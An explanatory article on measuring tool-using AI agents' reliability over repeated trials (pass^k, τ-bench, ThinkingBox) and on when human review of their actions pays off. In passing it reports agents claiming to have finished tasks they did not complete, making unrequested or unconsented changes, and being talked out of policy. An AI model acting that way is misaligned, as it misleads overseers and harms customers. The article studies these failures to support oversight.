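# How reliable tool-using AI agents must be to act without human review

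## Repeated-trial success and the forms of human review

A tool-using AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools, which are functions a developer connects to it, such as database queries, payments or shell commands. Firms use these agents to answer customers, handle invoices and maintain software. Because the agents act as well as write, their mistakes can send money to the wrong card or delete a table from a live database. An agent may also succeed at a task once and fail at the same task later, so one success is weak evidence that its work needs no human review.

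### A refund request, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test for customer-service agents, includes cases set in an imaginary online shop. In one, a customer named Mei Davis has received an order and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions on sale. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. In that case, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

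The agent starts with the shop's written policy and a list of tools. It finds the customer's account, opens the order and sees that the bottle cost $54.04. It searches the catalogue for cheaper beds and chairs and calculates that the exchange would save $41.64. It explains that she must choose between the return and the exchange, gives her both figures and waits for her answer. Once she agrees to the return, it calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and the credit card to refund.

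Repeated runs of this request can differ at almost any of these steps. The agent may overlook the one-time rule and begin with the exchange, after which the shop no longer permits the return. It may miss the cheapest chair and quote the wrong saving, or pick a different payment method. It may get all the arithmetic right but issue the return before the customer agrees. The customer's wording also varies between conversations, and a different opening message can lead the agent to take different steps.

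Some of this variation arises because language models draw each next word at random from a set of likely ones. Developers can turn that randomness down to zero on many models, but the runs still differ. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set it to zero wherever the settings allowed and still found low agreement between five runs of the same task. They attribute the remaining variation to rounding in the arithmetic, the load on the server and the scheduling of operations on the chips.

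Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested the same remedy, removing sampling randomness, on agents that operate a desktop computer. The share of tasks completed in three runs out of three rose by about five points for two small models and fell by about as much for another. Rewriting the tasks to spell out what counted as success helped more, raising GPT-5's share from 45% to 58%. The researchers took the missing details from the grading scripts, which no real customer could supply, so the gain is probably an upper estimate. Still, some of the inconsistency between runs comes from vague requests.

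### Measuring success over repeated trials

A *task* is one defined job with a checkable outcome, such as the Davis refund. A *trial* is one attempt at the task, starting with the database reset to its original state. The outcome is what the database holds at the end, which may differ from what the agent told the customer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

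Three measures summarise the trials:

- *pass^1*, also written pass@1, is the share of tasks an agent completes on a single attempt, averaged over tasks and trials.
- *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- *pass^k* (say "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks.

Programmers adopted pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for code generation, where an automatic test can pick the one working program out of ten. A customer-service desk cannot issue eight refunds and keep the best, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work of that sort. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a desktop agent ten times on each task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%, so its results varied between runs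 on about 42%.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The tester then averages over tasks. Suppose the agent handles a refund correctly on three trials out of five, and the tester wants pass^2. Five trials form ten different pairs. Three of those pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate is 3/10, or 0.30. The estimate of pass@2 comes from the same ten pairs: nine contain at least one success, which gives 0.90. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the pass@k estimator in just this way, as an average over every subset of k runs. With two more tasks the whole calculation looks like this:

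| Task | Successes in 5 trials | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel an order | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refund an item | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Change a flight | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

As a shortcut, some guides estimate pass^k by raising the observed success rate to the power k. For the refund, that gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The shortcut's estimates are too high on average, because a lucky set of trials raises the result more than an unlucky set lowers it. The error shrinks with more trials. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an explainer for developers, applies the shortcut to 70 successes in 100 trials and reports a pass^3 of 34.3%, where the counting formula gives 33.9%. The formula also requires at least k trials per task, so estimating pass^8 takes at least eight.

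### Two agents that both average 80%

A worse mistake is to raise the average success rate over all tasks to the power k, which assumes every task is equally hard. Two agents could both have a pass^1 of 80% but differ in which tasks they fail. If Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 17%. If Agent B always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth, its pass^8 is 80%, as it would be for any k.

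*Outcome consistency*, which measures how closely repeated attempts at a task agree, also distinguishes agents A and B. Rabanser and colleagues compute it by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Agent A scores 0.36 and agent B scores 1. An agent that failed every attempt would also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

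Both agents make mistakes at the same rate. If a shop receives 1,000 requests in the same proportions as the test, each agent gets about 200 wrong, and the chance that eight requests drawn at random all go well is 17% for both. Pass^k measures success on repeated attempts at the same task, not the chance of serving k different customers without an error. Unlike the average, it reflects how failures are distributed across tasks.

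That information determines how much work is left for people. Agent B's failures all belong to one kind of task. If the shop can recognise that kind when the request arrives, it can use a simple rule to send those 200 cases to staff, and the agent can handle the other 800 alone without error. Agent A's 200 failures could be anywhere, so staff would have to check all 1,000 cases to stop them. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that when an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, its developers can debug those tasks or put guardrails around them.

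This depends heavily on being able to identify the tasks that agent B fails. Unlike a test task, a live request has no known result attached. If agent B fails on orders paid for with two different cards, a rule can spot them. But if it fails whenever a customer is vague about what they want, the shop may find out only after the agent has acted. Agent B's errors are also systematic, so the same group of customers gets the wrong answer every time until somebody notices. Agent A would be the better choice for work in which an automatic check can easily reject a bad attempt before it does harm, since its pass@8 is above 99.9% while agent B's stays at 80%. Code with a thorough set of tests comes close to meeting that condition, but refunds mostly do not.

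### How τ-bench tests an agent

Real agents fall somewhere between A and B, and τ-bench was built around the measure that shows where. Its first version had 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 set at an airline. In each task, a second language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent never sees. The agent has a policy document and a set of tools for reading or changing the database. Seven of the shop's tools change the database and eight do not.

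Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one final database state would be correct. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates for ambiguities. The grading program compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent's replies contain the required facts, which in the Davis case are the two sums of money. The conversation can otherwise take any course.

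This makes grading quick and objective, but it misses some mistakes. An agent that issues the return without asking Mei Davis first breaks the shop's policy and still passes, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. When the agent should refuse a refund, the correct database is an unchanged one, so an agent that refuses for a bad reason can also pass. The answer key has also contained errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, and *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modelled on τ-bench, reports that invalid tasks remain even after revisions. Such errors distort the comparison between A and B, because an agent fails a task with a wrong answer key on every trial, which looks like a stable weakness of the agent. Anthropic advises developers to suspect the task first when a strong model never passes it.

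In the first results, from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was about 25%. That figure would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed on every shop task, like agent A, and 61% if it had been like agent B. So GPT-4o handled some tasks dependably, but on many others its success was partly luck.

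### Four ways to place a person

*Human review* means that a person checks an agent's action before it takes effect, or soon enough afterwards to undo it. A firm can arrange this in four ways, and the agent's capability alone does not determine which it uses. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision. In their view, developers can make a very capable agent ask for approval before every step, or let a less capable one work alone on a narrow task.

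Under *approval before each action*, the agent prepares the refund and an employee releases it. An erratic agent then wastes the employee's time, but a wrong refund goes out only if the employee misses it. Rabanser and colleagues credit this arrangement with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their uneven reliability. The review work also grows more directly with volume than under the other arrangements. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

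*Checking afterwards* means that the refund goes through and an employee looks at it later, perhaps with the rest of the day's refunds. This works only for actions that someone can still reverse. IMDA counts payments, sent messages and permanent deletions as irreversible. The Davis refund is a borderline case, because the shop can presumably cancel a return request the same afternoon but would have trouble recovering money already paid out. An audit that finds the error a month later may improve the agent, but it is not review in the sense used here.

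With *review of escalated cases only*, people review the cases handed over to them, and the agent completes the rest alone. The agent, a rule, a monitor or the customer can start this handover, called *escalation*. This is the natural arrangement for agent B. It helps with agent A only if some signal identifies the attempts that are going wrong, because the type of request does not predict failure.

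The last possibility is *no review*, where no one checks what the agent does. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this demands more of an agent than assisting a person does. If nobody can predict which one task in ten it will get wrong, it can still be a helpful assistant, but it should not work alone.

Most firms will want a mixture of these forms of review. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises developers to sort an agent's actions by impact and reversibility into those that run freely, those that run while an operator is notified, and those that wait for approval. IMDA describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent does this in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without asking but needs permission to edit them, and that permission lapses when the session ends. A suspicious command requires fresh approval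 even if the user has approved similar ones before.

Where to draw such lines depends on the firm's *error tolerance*, the highest rate of wrong actions it accepts for a given kind of action. A shop might accept one wrong refund in a hundred on water bottles but far fewer on office furniture. A benchmark score doesn't measure the rate of wrong actions directly, because it counts failed tasks. An agent that returns the bottle correctly but forgets to mention the $41.64 fails the τ-bench task, though the shop has nothing to undo, while one that refunds without consent passes. Before withdrawing its reviewers, a firm therefore has to know how often the agent takes a wrong action in live use and how many of those actions the reviewers were stopping. For each kind of action, it can do without reviewers only if the agent is reliable enough on its own to stay within the tolerance.

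## What repeated trials of current agents predict for live use

Repeated trials on a benchmark show how often an agent fails and whether it fails on the same tasks each time, both of which affect how much work is left for reviewers. They don't directly measure how often the agent will take a wrong action in a particular firm's live work, because the firm's customers, records and mix of requests differ from those in the test.

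### Repeated trials of office work

Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* moves τ-bench from a shop and an airline to an imaginary bank. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, wrote 698 documents covering the bank's accounts, cards and internal procedures. The average task draws on about 19 of these documents and takes 9.5 tool calls, though some tasks take as many as 33 calls. In one example, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The agent has to find both policies, notice that the order of the two requests matters, follow procedures that appear only in the documents, and later refuse a claim that contradicts the policy. Even when Sierra gave agents the right documents in March 2026, the best agent completed only about 40% of tasks.

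Microsoft's test, ThinkingBox, covers more kinds of business. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 tasks, which come from online retail, travel, car insurance and the internal help desks of a bank and a consultancy. Each agent attempts every task 20 times. As in τ-bench, the grade depends on the final database, so an agent fails if it misses a required change or makes one it shouldn't have.

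*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 45 audit workpapers, the spreadsheets where auditors record the evidence they have examined. Each agent completed every workpaper eight times. A run passed only if it met every point on a checklist that averaged ten items. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran several desktop agents three times per task.

| Test and date of results | Model | Attempts (k) | Single attempt | All k attempts | All k if tasks were equally hard |
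|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking support, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| Banking support, mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% |
| Desktop tasks, April 2026 | GPT-5 | 3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Audit workpapers, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69.2% | 44.4% | 5.2% |
| Audit workpapers, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 65.8% | 31.1% | 3.5% |
| ThinkingBox, autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | under 0.1% |
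| ThinkingBox, autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 45.6% | under 0.1% |

The last column shows the single-attempt score raised to the power k, which is what an agent would score if it had the same chance of success on every task. For GPT-5.5 on the banking tasks, 0.374^4 is about 2%, but the measured figure is 20.6%, about ten times as high. Its successes are therefore concentrated in some of the tasks. Once GPT-5.5 has solved a randomly chosen banking task, the chance that it solves the same task on the next three attempts is the four-attempt score divided by the single-attempt score, 20.6/37.4, or 55%. For GPT-5.2 it was 36%.

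It is harder to tell how dependable GPT-5.5 is on the tasks it does best. It might solve a fifth of the tasks every time and the others about 21% of the time. Or it might solve 46% of the tasks 82% of the time and never solve the rest. Both mixtures fit its pass^1 of 37.4% and pass^4 of 20.6%. In the first case, a bank could safely hand over a fifth of the work, while in the second, every kind of task would fail at least 18% of the time.

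Twenty attempts per task separate such cases much better. Sorting the ThinkingBox tasks by how many attempts succeeded gives this picture:

| Model | Single attempt | Tasks passed 20 times | Tasks passed 1 to 19 times | Tasks never passed | Share of all failures on never-passed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 26% |
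| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 14% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average success rate, but Opus 5 resembles agent B and GPT-5.4 resembles agent A. Most of Opus 5's failures are on tasks it never gets right, whereas GPT-5.4's results vary from run to run on two tasks in three. If a firm could recognise the never-passed tasks and send them to staff, Opus 5 would still fail about 16% of the time on the remaining tasks and GPT-5.4 about 28%. Neither is close to working without review on the full range of tasks. Even a perfect score over 20 runs leaves doubt about an agent's reliability, since an agent that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20.

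### Accuracy has risen faster than consistency

These tests compare models at one moment or over a few months. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton covered a longer period by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with verified answers and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data that tools returned.

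The study's overall reliability score averages consistency between runs, robustness to disturbances, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily, while the reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's companion site, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced, though noticeably more accurate.

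Newer agents fail less often, but it is still nearly as hard to predict which attempts will fail. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², where p is the chance of success on a task, gives steady failure the same score as steady success. An agent whose success rate rose from 20% to 80% on every task would score 0.36 both times, although its failures had fallen by three quarters. On the tracker, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the most accurate completes 80.0% and has 0.85. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that succeeds about half the time.

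With only five runs per task, the scores also somewhat overstate the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeds on exactly half of its attempts in the long run should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly, so its average score is 0.20. Princeton chose to describe the runs it observed instead of correcting for this. An earlier version of the formula understated consistency by giving a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so consistency scores quoted from the first preprint are too low.

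The study's count of broken rules is more directly useful to a firm that issues refunds. A language model checked the τ-bench transcripts for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and customers talking the agent out of its policy. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. But incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. An agent can therefore look much safer overall and still be weakest at handling payments, the task a shop most wants to hand over.

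### The newest models

Results since September 2026 show that the leading models differ in consistency as well as average success. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026), which tests software engineering in unfamiliar code, ran each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. A team that can test several attempts and keep the best would choose Opus 5.5, while a team that must act on the first attempt has reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra.

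Comparing total scores across repeated runs of a benchmark can hide how much an agent's results vary on individual tasks. In the same test, Claude Fable 5.1's total score was the steadiest of any model, moving by about 0.4 points between runs, but its scores on individual tasks varied the most. Gains and losses on different tasks cancelled out in the total, though a user whose task had a bad run would still get a bad result.

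Scores on banking support have risen further. Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking* leaderboard in autumn 2026 with 51.3%, and Grok 4.6 scored 50.7%. The test conditions may differ from Sierra's, so the gain over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. If 51.3% is an average over single attempts, pass^4 could be anywhere from 7% to 51%.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested the leading models of November 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on questions that most people find easy. For example, one question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered without tools, so the results bear only indirectly on agents. The 544 questions form 136 families of four slight variations, and each model answered every question six times.

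GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts and had a pass^4 of 97.5%, so almost all its errors fell on questions it got wrong every time. Agent B has the same pattern, which lets a firm keep the agent away from the tasks it fails. But Astra's probability of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each was only 92.4%. For Fable 5.2, the three figures were 93.4%, 91.5% and 73.7%. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing the very similar questions in its family. In most families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time.

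If tool-using agents behave the same way, it will be hard to write a rule that separates the requests they always fail from the rest. A shop's agent might reliably mishandle one exchange request and reliably complete another that looks just like it. But the result may not carry over in full, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed. Refund requests involve little vision and are not selected for difficulty.

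### From test scores to live failures

A customer rarely makes the same request k times, so pass^k does not convert into a number of live failures. The average failure rate does, provided each kind of request counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

expected failures = N × (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …),

where N is the number of requests, w is the share of requests of one kind, and f is the agent's failure rate on that kind. An agent that receives 10,000 requests a day and gets 98% of them right fails 200 times a day, however the failures are distributed.

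The mix of tasks can greatly change how many failures a firm should expect. Claude Opus 5 completed 81% of ThinkingBox's retail tasks but only 50% of its travel bookings. A firm with 10,000 requests a day, 90% like the retail tasks and 10% like the bookings, should expect about 2,200 failures a day. A firm with the opposite mix should expect about 4,700. Both firms would expect 3,350 if they relied on the headline score of 66.5%, which weights five kinds of business almost equally.

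Pass^k adds information about how the number of failures will change with the mix of requests. Suppose all 200 daily failures come from one kind of request that makes up 2% of the total. If a product recall triples that share, failures rise to 600 a day. If every kind of request failed at the same rate instead, the recall would leave the total at 200.

Scattered failures can also lead an agent to treat identical cases differently, which the daily total of failures doesn't show. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that, given the same request and policy, approves a refund on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two. Two customers in identical circumstances can then get different decisions, and the airline may face a complaint or a lawsuit. Scattered failures also matter when the same job repeats. An agent that reconciles the same accounts every night and succeeds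 98% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 30 nights without a failure.

An agent's failure rate in live use can be higher or lower than its test scores suggest. ThinkingBox's simulated customers are patient, stick to one goal and never misremember an order number, which makes the agent's work easier than it would be in a call centre. Real customers also phrase the same request in many ways. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled tool failures well, but many had trouble when an instruction was reworded. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%.

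However, designers build benchmarks to be difficult. A customer-service desk gets many requests that are too easy to include in a test, such as questions about where a parcel is, and an agent may handle nearly all of them. A firm therefore needs to measure failure rates on its own work. Hong (2026) did this for the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, testing six models on tasks from its staff's work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

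ThinkingBox gives some idea of how often a failed task also involves a wrong action. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had called a tool that changes data and then ended the conversation as if it had finished. In 43%, the database contained a change that should not have been there. Sierra saw the same problem in its bank, where some models did what the customer wanted and then did something unrequested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer wanted only a replacement card. So many of these failures would leave a firm with changes to undo. Two thirds of the failed attempts in ThinkingBox ended without an error message in the last tool response, so a supervisor who skimmed the transcripts would have missed most of the failures.

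### How errors add up over a long task

An agent has more chances to make an error in a longer job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error ruins the job, the chance of completing 20 steps is 0.99^20, or about 82%. For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.95% of the time, which is one error in 2,000 steps instead of one in 100.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model of this kind for the length of tasks, measured by the time a skilled person would need. He was trying to explain results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which showed success falling as tasks got longer. In Ord's model the agent faces the same risk of failure in every minute of the task, called a constant hazard. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, much as a radioactive substance decays:

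success rate = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Setting the success rate to 99% gives t = h × log₂(1/0.99), which is about h/69. An agent that succeeds on half of all eight-hour tasks would thus reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. At 90%, the limit would be about 73 minutes.

This penalty assumes that failures are independent from one step to the next. ThinkingBox allows a rough check, because Li and colleagues report both the average number of actions a task requires and the average success rate of 14 models. Retail tasks take 4.4 actions and the models completed 59% of them, which corresponds to 89% success per action. At that rate, the models should complete 35% of travel bookings, which take 8.8 actions, and they completed 40%. Car insurance tasks take only 4.7 actions, but the models completed 33%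 of them instead of the predicted 57%, so the kind of work can matter more than the number of actions.

Agents also recover from some of their errors, which the simple arithmetic does not account for. Claude Opus 5 made about ten tool calls per attempt on ThinkingBox, and on average 1.7 of them returned an error. If those errors had been independent and each had been fatal, it would have completed fewer than one task in five, but it completed two in three. Yet 96% of its failures involved a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful search from which it did not recover. The error rate that compounds is therefore the rate of errors the agent fails to repair, and a developer can lower it by making mistakes easier to notice as well as by preventing them.

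Ord's ratio of 1/69 also assumes that all tasks of a given length are equally risky, which the repeated trials contradict. Mixing safe and risky tasks makes the ratio smaller. If half of an agent's tasks carry a hazard of 0.2 failures per hour and the other half 1.8, the agent succeeds half the time on 58-minute tasks but reaches 99% only on 36-second tasks, which are about 1/96 as long. The ratio shrinks because the safe tasks keep the success rate up at long lengths, while the risky tasks still cause most of the failures at short lengths.

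If the risk instead grows as a task proceeds, for instance because the agent loses track of what it has already done, short tasks would be safer than Ord's model implies. The seven-minute figure is best taken as a warning that an agent with a respectable record on long tasks may still be far from dependable on much shorter ones. A firm that can sort its tasks by risk may do considerably better by giving the agent longer tasks that are safe.

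### Whether capability makes reliability testing redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that better accuracy would make separate measurements of reliability unnecessary only if it were perfect, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. They add that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can have quite different patterns of failure.

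Some recent evidence favours the objection. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, on finding the causes of faults in computer systems, with three attempts per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved on some attempts and not others fell from about a third to 7–8%. The extra capability therefore mostly improved consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra's small gap on easy questions, between 97.8% and 97.5%, also fits this pattern.

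A model's score on a single attempt can be a poor guide to its consistency over repeated attempts. On ThinkingBox, GPT-6 Astra trails GPT-5.4 by seven points on a single attempt but passes 103 more tasks on all 20 attempts. On the audit workpapers, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are about three points apart on one attempt and 13 apart over eight attempts. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

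Each side is right for some values of pass^1. For a given pass^1, pass^8 is lowest when all tasks are equally hard and highest when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. At a pass^1 of 66%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 4% to 66%, so the average is a poor predictor of repeated success. At 98%, pass^8 must be between 85% and 98%, and at 99.9% its possible values span less than one percentage point. Agents on the banking and audit tests still have pass^1 scores low enough to leave a wide range of possible pass^8 values.

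Even at a 98% success rate, a firm with 10,000 requests a day has 200 failures, and their pattern still determines how many cases staff must check. The pattern stops affecting that number only when the average rate of wrong actions is within the firm's error tolerance, because the firm can then accept every failure, wherever it occurs.

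## Deriving the required reliability from the costs of errors and review

The error rate a firm should accept depends on the cost of each wrong action and the cost of preventing it. A shop that loses $40 on a wrong refund can accept a much higher error rate than one that sends $20,000 to the wrong supplier. With a short calculation, a firm can turn these costs into a reliability threshold for each kind of action. The calculation works poorly for some serious harms, for which firms and regulators have other standards.

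### The break-even rule

The calculation needs four quantities:

- q, the error rate, is the share of the agent's actions that are wrong.
- L is the average loss from a wrong action that nobody catches.
- d, the catch rate, is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops.
- c is the cost of reviewing one action, including the cost of the delay.

Without review, the firm expects to lose qL per action. With review, it pays c every time and still loses q(1 − d)L on the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is cheaper when c + q(1 − d)L is less than qL, which simplifies to

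qdL > c.

The left side is the loss that an average check prevents, and the right side is the price of the check. The highest error rate at which unreviewed action is cheaper is therefore

q* = c / (dL).

Manufacturers have long used a similar rule for deliveries from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the version in W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*, in which the cheapest policy, under certain conditions, is to inspect either every item or none. If all the items are equally likely to be faulty and checking one is worth the cost, checking the rest is too. A firm may still want spot checks to estimate q.

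Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The rule replaces the catch rate with r, the error rate that remains after review, and review is worth its cost when q is greater than r + c/L. This version shows more clearly that review can do harm. If tired reviewers leave 5% of refunds wrong, including mistakes they introduce, then reviewing an agent that gets only 4% wrong increases the number of errors.

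### Three illustrative cases

The costs and catch rates below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Action | Loss per uncaught error | Review cost | Catch rate | Break-even error rate q* | q* if the catch rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $40 | $2 | 0.8 | 6.25% (1 in 16) | 12.5% |
| Supplier payment | $20,000 | $10 | 0.9 | 0.056% (1 in 1,800) | 0.11% |
| Change to live software | $500,000 | $100 | 0.7 | 0.029% (1 in 3,500) | 0.057% |

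An agent that gets 98% of actions right could issue these refunds without review, but its error rate would be 36 times too high for the payments and 70 times too high for the software changes.

Delay can change the threshold substantially. Suppose the software change would repair an outage, and waiting for a reviewer costs the firm another $5,000 in lost sales. The cost of review rises to $5,100 and q* rises to about 1.5%, so the firm might reasonably let an agent make a repair that the agent would otherwise have to submit for approval.

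Lonkar concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of field in a document, and the same holds for actions. When reviewers are scarce, the cases they should check also depend on the size of the loss. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a firm that can review only k cases should choose the k with the largest expected saving. With the figures above, reviewing a refund that has a 10% chance of being wrong saves $1.20 after the cost of the check, while reviewing a payment with a 0.1% chance of being wrong saves $8. The firm should therefore review the payment first, even though the refund is a hundred times more likely to be wrong.

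### When reviewers catch fewer errors

A lower catch rate raises q* because it makes review worse value, even though the agent is no safer. At the original threshold, the shop loses an average of $2.50 on each unreviewed refund. If the catch rate halves, the threshold doubles, and the average loss at the threshold rises to $5. The rule only compares reviewing the agent with not reviewing it, and sometimes the firm should instead improve the reviews or keep the work with its staff.

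Catching an error usually requires both detecting and correcting it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the US food-assistance programme, with AI flagging suspect payments and staff correcting them. If the AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and staff correct 80% of those, the catch rate is only 64%. When jurisdictions relied on AI flags alone, 21 met their error target if staff corrected every flagged error, but only 17 did if staff corrected 60%. Even an AI that flagged every detectable error would miss some types entirely, so for those types d is zero and no amount of this kind of review is worth paying for.

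The catch rate may also depend on how many errors the reviewer expects. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked drafts by another AI and chose how many facts to look up. Almost every reviewer checked either everything or nothing, switching near the break-even rate. When reviewers were told the error rate was 3% but it was actually 30%, they looked up fewer facts and missed more errors. If people behave similarly, a firm that tells its staff the agent is reliable lowers d, the catch rate. A catch rate measured when errors were common would then be too high for an agent that has since improved.

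Reviewers also block some correct actions. If they wrongly block 2% of good refunds, at $10 each in rework and apologies, the refund threshold rises from 6.25% to about 6.8%. False alarms matter more as errors become rarer, because nearly everything the reviewer sees is correct. *The More the Better?* (2026) compares single AI reviewers with teams of them on financial memos. It estimates how costly a missed defect must be, relative to a false alarm, to justify a team that catches more defects but also raises more false alarms. When only 1% to 5% of items were defective, the required cost ratio was roughly 10 to 60 times higher than at the memos' own defect rate.

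### Where the rule fails

The break-even rule does not account for volume. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, adds a limit on total annual losses and applies it to a hypothetical refund desk. One refund in a hundred is unsafe, each unsafe refund that gets through costs $200, and the firm will accept losses of $300,000 a year. At 300 refunds a day, it would lose $219,000 a year without any review. At 1,644 a day, it would lose $1.2 million, so it would have to stop about 75% of the unsafe refunds to stay within its limit. Its staff can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see, so they would stop only 31% of all unsafe refunds.

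Each check at this desk prevents an average loss of $1.70. If a check cost $2, review would fail the break-even rule at both volumes, but the loss limit would still require it at the higher one. To stay within that limit without review, no more than 1.37% of refunds can be unsafe at 300 a day, and no more than 0.25% at 1,644.

Rare, very large losses make L hard to estimate. Suppose 99 of every 100 bad software changes cost $1,000 each and the other costs $50 million. The average is about $500,000, as in the table. But a firm that has seen 50 bad changes has a 60% chance of never having seen a $50 million loss. It would then estimate L at $1,000 and set q* at 14%, 500 times too high. Even if a firm knows the true average, that figure doesn't reflect that it might not survive a $50 million loss. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score,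 because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They treat any worsening in safety violations as a breach of a hard limit.

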